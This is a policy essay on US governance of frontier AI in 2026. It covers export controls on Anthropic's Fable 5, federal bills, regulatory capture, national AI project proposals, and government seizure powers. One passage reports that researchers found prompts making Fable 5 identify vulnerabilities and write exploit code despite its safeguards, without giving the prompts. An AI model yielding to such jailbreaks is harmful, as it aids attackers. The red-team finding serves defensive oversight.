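The penalties are small. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that state laws cap them at between $1 million and $3 million. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a $3 million fine would be about 0.0003% of its value. Companies that take safety seriously would comply anyway, but others could treat the fine as a minor expense.

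The main federal document is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It requires agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

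Industry officials had lobbied over the length of the access period. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. On paper, a developer can therefore decline to take part and release its model whenever it likes.

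*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That is at least a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins. The paper also describes the administration's current approach as licensing in all but name.

### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

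Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on a single company, Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5, the general-use version, had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

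On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department telling it to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an American official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm advised customers to identify every internal tool that might use the two models and to check which foreign staff could use them.

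Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

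The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but covered foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The larger difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who queries Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. Under Commerce's own 2016 guidance, potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

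The government could reply that a foreign company can acquire much of the technology without seeing the weights, by training its own model on thousands of Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing, because the same rules exempt compiled software even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks it can plausibly argue that particular dangerous answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. But that argument supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop those answers. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted the existing law covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June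 challenged the order on this ground.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor, and later reported that every model it tested, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. If that is right, removing Fable 5 would have denied attackers very little. However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting the model back on sale.

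Anthropic and the government settled the matter by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

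In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for their research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly risk the government switching off its products at any time. The executive order had made early access voluntary, but after 18 days without its best product, Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse.

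The NRC can also shut a plant immediately, as it did at Peach Bottom, but it gives reasons and the operator can demand a hearing. Anthropic received a private letter, and there was no published standard for what would count as safe enough. The government also did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted in a separate dispute. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must write standards and a procedure if the government wants to switch models on and off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism.

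### Approval, inspection or liability: three federal bills

Congress is considering several such procedures, but none had become law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues compare the three most serious. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up official evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in when the government steps in and who is responsible for mistakes.

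Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a regulator's *approval* before a developer could release an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to nuclear licensing. Under the Act, the argument over Fable 5 would have taken place before 9 June, when nobody yet depended on the model. Officials would also have a reason to delay, because the public blames regulators for approving a dangerous model but seldom notices when they hold up a useful one.

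The FRONTIER Act relies more on inspection. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July, with Lori Trahan among the co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this version would require developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, with heavier duties for larger companies. Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but without such standards they would have less basis for calling the plan itself inadequate.

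The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much like resident bank examiners, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Under that power, officials would have had to show that Fable 5 posed such a danger, which they did not do in the June letter. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

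Liability has an advantage over approval, because the government does not have to predict which model will cause harm. It gives the developer, who knows most about the product, a reason to be careful. But a company can pay only what it owns, and the worst accidents could cost far more. The nuclear industry deals with this through compulsory insurance and a shared industry fund.

The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could have cost $365 million, compared with a few million dollars at most under the state laws. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

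The leading bills no longer include that trade, and none would override stronger state laws. Safety and consumer groups had campaigned for this. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies also asked for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government rather than the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the demand for government-set standards. A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident, as TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports.

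### Would regulators end up protecting the companies?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks close supervision would go wrong even without state ownership. He borrows his argument from the economist Alfred Kahn, who studied utility commissions in 1971. A commission responsible for an industry's performance needs the existing companies to stay healthy, because it relies on them to deliver the service. Over time it starts to treat their interests as the public's. It shields them from newcomers, and the companies put their effort into pleasing officials. Economists call this *regulatory capture*. Thierer expects AI firms under such a system to use the rules to keep competitors out.

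Kahn's best evidence comes from airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes from 1938, and between 1950 and 1974 it granted none of the 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the industry. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged about half as much for trips of similar length. Kahn later ran the board under President Carter and concluded that the only solution was to abolish it, which Congress did.

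Utility pricing can also distort investment. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company earning a fixed return on its capital has a reason to build more than it needs. An AI company under the same formula could raise its allowed profit by building another data centre, even if its customers didn't need it.

But Congress abolished only the controls on fares and routes. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft and license pilots, and flying kept getting safer while fares fell. The airline case is strong evidence against letting officials set AI prices or decide which companies may compete, but much weaker evidence against safety rules.

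Safety regulators can also be captured. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Safety rules can also slow innovation. In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. High building costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of that gap, but slow and expensive licensing contributed.

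AI companies are already trying to shape their own rules. In June, Anthropic called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. A draft bill it had been circulating among lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Lobbying Congress can be a first step towards capturing a regulator, though the two are not the same. The moat Thierer describes is less of a danger where the rules exempt small companies, as New York's revenue threshold does, because a start-up can then challenge the leaders before it has to pay for the same level of compliance.

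Supporters of utility rules answer that the dominant companies are already shielded from competition. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that a few companies dominate chips and cloud computing, and that the government should require them to serve all customers on equal terms or to separate their cloud businesses from their AI businesses. Sitaraman also leads the Vanderbilt group that proposed a public AI industry. These rules are meant to help new companies enter the market, unlike those of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out.

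The telephone industry offers evidence for both sides, because the same regulator first protected AT&T's monopoly control of its network and later limited it. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission upheld AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep calls private, and a court overruled the decision. In 1968 the commission ordered AT&T to let customers connect other companies' devices to its network, which opened the market for the modems that later linked home computers to the internet.

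Equal-access rules look more useful for AI than price control, because the companies that own the computers also invest in AI developers or compete with them. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, is one of its major investors and sells its own AI models. Amazon researchers also produced the report that led the government to pull Fable 5. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, and it lost money on the shutdown as an investor. But a developer that depends on a competitor's computers has good reason to want a regulator that can make the competitor treat it fairly.

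## What would a military-led national AI project consist of?

The best-known plan for such a project began as a prediction in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a former OpenAI safety researcher who had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. The chapter *IV. The Project* forecasts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, whether or not officials do it well. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the essay useful but warned that it relied on a lot of speculation.

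His first premise is that superintelligence would matter more in war than any existing weapon, so a lead of a few months could decide a conflict. He then argues that start-ups are unfit to control superintelligence. They cannot stop Chinese spies from copying their model weights, which he thinks would alone justify a government project. A chief executive with sole control of it would also have something like a private nuclear arsenal. He predicts a year in which AI systems do most AI research and the situation changes every week, too fast for a regulator that takes years to write standards. He concedes that regulation might suit a world where AI develops more slowly, which means much of his case depends on rapid progress.

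The organisation Aschenbrenner describes resembles a defence contractor more than a nationalised company. The leading developers would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The venture would deal with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the venture would build a trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials, because Congress knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project.

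Allies would join too, including Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, and Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear work. Other countries would share the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

### How the forecast compares with 2026

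Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. December 2026 is only the start of that period, so it is too early to say his forecast was wrong.

He was right that a frightening demonstration would alarm officials into changing their minds. His example was the autonomous hacking of critical systems, which is close to what Mythos and GPT-6.2 Astra have since been shown to do. On 29 September the White House issued an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence". Five days later President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

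But there is no public sign that the task force will build any models. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Such broad consultation would be unusual for a secret weapons programme. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes Vance praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The developers have not merged, and the main bills in Congress would regulate them as private companies.

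The May agreements on classified networks moved the Pentagon's relationship with AI companies partway towards the one Aschenbrenner predicted. However, AI companies mostly sell the military the same models they developed for everyone, whereas Boeing designs a bomber to the air force's specification.

He also thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories might trigger the project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project, says that China has almost certainly already penetrated all the laboratories. No public scandal of that kind has followed. The nearest so far came in December, when members of Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion.

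The evidence that AI companies have weak security is better than the evidence of theft. In 2024 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but not a foreign intelligence service. RAND researchers also concluded that keeping model weights from a determined state might be impossible without government help. That supports government guards, vetting and intelligence sharing, but it does not show that the government has to run the laboratory, since officials can help protect a data centre that a company owns.

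### A Manhattan Project by purchase order

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposed a similar idea. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. All twelve commissioners approved the report.

The commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

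The recommendation is a procurement plan, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Ownership of the companies would not change, and the recommendation does not give a budget, create a laboratory or name an agency to run the work. Two years later, Congress had not set up the programme.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. One practical difference is that the Manhattan Project grew out of university physics, with no atomic industry to take over. An AI project would start with several rival companies that already have products, investors and paying customers, and much of the work of designing it would be deciding what to do with those companies.

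### Take over the companies or start again?

Barnett and Scher say the government could create a national project by nationalising existing developers, building its own laboratory or partnering with private companies. Taking over existing companies would be quickest because they already have the teams, code and model weights. The state would also inherit their debts and customers.

A new laboratory could have strict security from the first day and would have no chatbot business to wind down. But it would have to hire its staff from the companies it was trying to overtake.

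*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, cites Meta as a warning. The company hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay worth tens of millions of dollars, yet by early 2026 it had not rejoined the leaders.

The government could also pick one company and give it the chips, contracts and data. jhallard thinks it would most likely choose a cooperative company that had fallen behind, and that the company's rivals would then give up, removing the competition that had kept everyone moving quickly. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of several separate teams within one national project, which would preserve some rivalry but divide the chips between the teams.

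### Whose employees, and which department?

The project's staff could work for a contractor instead of becoming civil servants. At most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the government owns the site while a university or company employs the scientists. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, on these terms from 1943. The arrangement would suit an AI project because the ordinary federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI researchers earn. It would not solve the pay problem completely, because on most cost-based contracts the government reimburses only a little over $600,000 a year for each employee, though agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers.

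The choice of department would affect what the project worked on first. The Defense Department has the largest budget and long experience of managing contractors, but it would tend to put military uses first. Intelligence agencies are used to keeping secrets, and the NSA's director already decides which models the June executive order covers. But an agency that spies by exploiting software flaws has a reason to leave some of them unfixed, which would conflict with the project's purpose if its first job was defence.

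The Energy Department is a civilian agency that makes nuclear warheads. It has classified sites, supercomputers and its own system of security clearances, so it could run a secret project without military leadership. It has less experience with commercial software, and the armed forces would still be its most important customer.

### What happens to everyone else?

Private rivals would compete with the project for chips and staff. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would effectively ban private frontier training without an explicit law, and lawyers disagree about whether the act allows it.

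Aschenbrenner expects companies to sell civilian superintelligence once the most dangerous period has passed, much as Boeing built long-range bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Unlike the airlines in that example, though, businesses and hospitals already use frontier models and could lose access to them during the project. A workable project would probably let companies go on selling older models while reserving the newest ones for itself. Even then, developers would lose customer feedback on the newest models, which helps them train the next ones.

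Foreign researchers are harder to accommodate. American security clearances normally require citizenship, and jhallard notes that a meaningful share of frontier staff hold visas or dual nationality. The Manhattan Project faced the same problem and accepted foreign scientists despite the risk. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien when he began work on it, and Hans Bethe had fled Germany. Klaus Fuchs, who had also fled Germany, came with the British team and passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Excluding foreigners would have kept Fuchs out, but also several of the scientists who made the bomb work.

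Researchers would largely stop publishing, though less would change than in 1942, because the leading companies already keep their best methods secret. A halt in publishing can also reveal a secret project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin after noticing that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could watch for the same sign now by tracking AI experts who stop publishing or disappear from public view.

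### Who could stop the work?

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already put AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. The paper also assumes that AGI could arrive within the decade and be extremely dangerous if developed carelessly. It proposes seven safeguards, drawing on interviews with specialists.

The most detailed proposal covers how bad news would reach the project's leaders. Technical teams would report to them at regular intervals, whenever the teams increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who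 disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously.

Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, the project would need a written argument that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse a new training run or wider permissions for a model, and would limit how much research AI systems could do on their own. Internal auditors would check how managers handled risk, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe.

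Two of the safeguards concern other countries. One group would follow foreign AI projects and prepare for crises such as stolen weights or a military threat. Another would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, including controls built into chips, in case the project ought to stop racing.

A board that can refuse a training run is difficult to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's plan. He compares the task to fighting a war, with leaders making life-or-death decisions on poor information. The board would be most useful in that situation, but a president or defence secretary would also be most likely to think there was no time to consult it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its authority because senior officials could ignore an internal rule whenever they wanted to.

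### Two less military designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes bringing in allied governments before the project becomes large. Its US-led partnership would agree on a pilot project, run it, and increase investment only as the results justified it. The partnership would then absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The paper argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less threatening than one run by a single state or by large technology companies.

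Aschenbrenner also wants allies, but mainly to win a race. The partnership is meant to make the race less necessary, and its gradual approach lets governments stop if the pilot fails. The drawback is that institutions of this kind would take years or decades to set up, according to the 2024 paper. The proposal also assumes that progress will continue to depend on very large, visible concentrations of chips. If developers could spread training across many small sites, first access to the best chips would be a weaker reason to join.

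The United States already has a national AI project, the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge of. It joins the 17 national laboratories' scientific data and supercomputers into a single platform for AI research. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. A month later the department announced memorandums of understanding, rather than contracts, with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

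The mission therefore leaves frontier development with the companies and uses their models for government science. Its budget is also modest. Coleman (2026), in *They Announced Genesis in Public*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have promised computing and model access worth about $2.5 billion. Congress turned down a request for a separate $1.2 billion budget. Coleman's newsletter presents the programme as a psychological operation against the public, so these figures need confirmation from a more reliable source.

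### What would it cost?

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's prices. Even the adjusted figure understates the effort, because the American economy was much smaller then. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of national output in their peak years. Barnett and Scher put the share at about half a percent.

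There is no official estimate of what a national AI project would cost, but current spending gives a rough idea. The OECD expects the five biggest US technology companies to invest $660 billion in 2026. If a third of that supports frontier AI, which is a guess, a project that replaced this spending would need about $220 billion a year. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, built over four years, would cost a similar amount, about $250 billion a year. The table assumes a US economy of about $31 trillion.

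| Spending | Amount per year | Share of US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, all reported commitments counted in one year | $7.5 billion | 0.02% |
| Manhattan Project's peak share, applied to today's economy | $125 billion | 0.4% |
| One third of the five companies' 2026 investment | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Trillion-dollar cluster built over four years | $250 billion | 0.8% |
| All of the five companies' 2026 investment | $660 billion | 2.1% |

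A full national project would cost nearly twice the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project did at its peak. The spending might also have to last longer, because AI chips fall behind within a few years, while some of the wartime plants operated for decades. The United States could afford it, since private investors are already spending much more than this.

How much taxpayers would have to pay depends largely on whether the project kept its commercial customers. A joint venture that continued to sell AI services could cover part of its costs and perhaps attract private capital. A secret laboratory that served only the government would need all its funding from Congress every year, and lawmakers have been reluctant to provide even $1.2 billion for Genesis.

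### Would the researchers stay?

Money and chips would be of limited use if the people who knew how to use them left. jhallard argues that there is no reliable recipe for a leading model. Researchers make risky choices about training under time pressure, and much of their skill is never written down. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. Many senior researchers are already rich, so another million dollars may matter less to them than whether they believe in the work.

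In the essay's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals to help with military tasks. The company complies but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with safety researchers, and managers spend their time reorganising teams. Investors become alarmed, and the government rescues the company in return for board seats but ends up controlling a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

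This is a thought experiment, and jhallard says many of the details will turn out to be wrong. Secret state laboratories have attracted and kept brilliant people before. Los Alamos recruited many of the world's best physicists to a remote plateau despite censored mail and modest pay. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience, after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The NSA has employed large numbers of mathematicians for decades on work they cannot publish.

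jhallard's own evidence gives this reply some support. OpenAI attracted top researchers when it was a non-profit that offered little prospect of wealth, so a mission can make up for lower pay. A government could add retention bonuses and more computing power than any company could offer. Anthropic engineers have reportedly worked inside the NSA already, which suggests that at least some would accept.

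But the wartime physicists joined a project they believed in during a world war, and many returned to universities within months of the war's end. A researcher at a company the state has just seized is in a different position, particularly if the company had been resisting the military. Whether researchers stayed would also depend largely on where else they could go. If the government took over only Anthropic, its staff could move to OpenAI or Google. If it merged every American developer, they could only go abroad, change fields or retire. The objection is therefore stronger against seizing one company than against the single merged project that Aschenbrenner predicted.

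Automation may also weaken the staff's bargaining power, as jhallard accepts. Every frontier developer is trying to hand more of its research to AI systems. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure, but one run by 15 executives and a large number of AI agents would look much more like an ordinary defence contractor. If the government waited, the people most likely to walk out might no longer be able to stop the work.

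## What can a government legally command or seize?

A national project would need legal authority over any company that refused to join. American law gives the president several powers over private firms, but Congress wrote most of them with steel, ships and foreign spies in mind, and courts have barely tested how they apply to AI developers. The government can use these powers more easily on companies and property than on people. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, so engineers at a seized laboratory could still resign unless Congress conscripted AI researchers.

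### Reports and priority orders

Officials who want to command an AI company usually start with the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. jhallard points out that presidents have mostly used it on heavy industry, including aluminium, titanium and, during the pandemic, medical supplies. Most of its powers are temporary, but Congress has renewed them dozens of times.

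The mildest of these powers lets the president demand information. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used it to make companies report any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, along with their safety-test results and their plans for protecting model weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations. Companies that complied could still train and release any model they liked. Critics objected that Congress had meant the act to speed up production, not to supervise an industry. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The power itself remains, so a later president could demand the same reports as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

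A priority order goes further by requiring a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other work. The act protects the company from claims by customers whose orders it delays as a result. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of these orders a year, nearly all of them routine. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The threat of prison would deter managers more than the fine would deter a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

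Priority orders work well for chips and data centres. The Pentagon could place orders with the cloud companies that rent computers to OpenAI and Anthropic, which would push both developers down the queue. Taking the whole supply would be harder. The president may not use the act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and essential, and that the armed forces cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting that market. A project that tried to deprive private developers of computing power would have to meet these conditions.

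The act is harder to apply to models. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon could probably order an existing model on the developer's usual terms. If the Pentagon wanted that model without the usual limits on its use, the developer would argue that those limits were part of its terms. If the Pentagon wanted a retrained model, the developer would reply that it did not supply one.

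The closest precedent for ordering a company to make a new product is weak. In March 2020 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors build ventilators, which it had never sold. But the company was already preparing to make them with a specialist manufacturer, and it signed a $489 million contract, so no court had to rule on the order. jhallard, who claims no legal expertise, thinks the law on new products is unclear even for ventilators and less clear for AI, because the government cannot specify in advance exactly what training should produce.

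### Secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order on a patent application if a defence agency finds that publishing it would harm national security. The inventor may not then disclose the invention or seek a patent abroad without permission. An order lasts a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. Roughly 6,000 orders are in force. Violating an order can lead to two years in prison. An inventor who loses money because of an order can claim compensation.

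The law applies to private inventions as well as government work. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had designed. The government withdrew the order within months, after a public protest.

An AI developer can largely avoid secrecy orders by keeping its methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them, and nobody patents model weights. The president cannot simply classify the developer's research either, because the classification rules cover only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret no matter who produces it. Congress would have to pass a similar law to cover private AI research.

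### Refusing to buy

The government is also a customer, and it has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. But to ban a company from all federal contracts, it normally has to give notice, state a reason such as fraud or poor performance, and let the company respond.

Two newer laws let the government exclude suppliers faster on security grounds. A 2010 law, now section 3252 of the military code, lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads a similar power over information technology, under section 4713 of the procurement code. Both require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither lets the government take a company's product or stop the company from selling it to civilians. For a firm that sells mostly to businesses, the greater danger is that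 exclusion will frighten away other customers.

### Emergency powers and the steel mills

Declaring a national emergency gives a US president limited power over AI companies. The main statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president freeze foreign-owned property and block foreign transactions when a threat comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president could use it to cut off a Chinese investor or customer from an American developer, but it contains no general power to take over an American-owned company. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. A separate communications law lets the president take control of radio stations and wire networks, with compensation, during a war or the threat of one. Whether that law would cover data centres is untested.

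*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* is the leading case on what a president can seize without a statute. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills for the government, so the seizure changed little in their daily operations.

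The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the order needed a basis in an act of Congress or in the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Being commander-in-chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep a labour dispute from halting production. Two statutes, including the DPA, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. Its lawyers had called the DPA's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

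Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president had the most power when acting with Congress's approval and the least when acting against its wishes. Where Congress had been silent, the president's power would depend on the circumstances. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes, so Jackson judged that Truman was acting against its wishes.

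A president who seized OpenAI by decree would face much the same problem. Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and a court could infer that Congress did not want presidents to have it. One seizure power from the period survives in the military draft law. It lets the president take over a plant, again with compensation, if the owner refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorised solely for the armed forces. Government lawyers might try to stretch this power to cover a data centre that refused to train a military model. They would have to persuade a court that a model is an "article" and that a data centre is the kind of facility Congress had in mind in 1948.

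### What a purchase would cost

Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing a law to acquire a developer. The Fifth Amendment would still require "just compensation", which normally means the market price on the day of the taking. The taking must also be for a public use, but courts interpret that so broadly that national defence would easily qualify.

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. US defence spending is about $1 trillion a year.

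| Purchase | Price | Share of one year's defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI | $852 billion | 85% |
| All of Anthropic | $965 billion | 97% |
| Both companies | $1,817 billion | 182% |
| 51% of both | $927 billion | 93% |

Buying the two companies would therefore cost nearly as much as two years of military spending, not including the cost of training runs. The government would own valuable businesses in return, and it could borrow the $1,817 billion, which would cost about $73 billion a year in interest at 4%. These prices come from private funding rounds, in which investors bought small stakes, so a court could arrive at very different figures. The court would also have to decide how much the government's own actions had changed the price. An owner can object if officials drive down a company's value by threatening to take it and then offer the lower amount.

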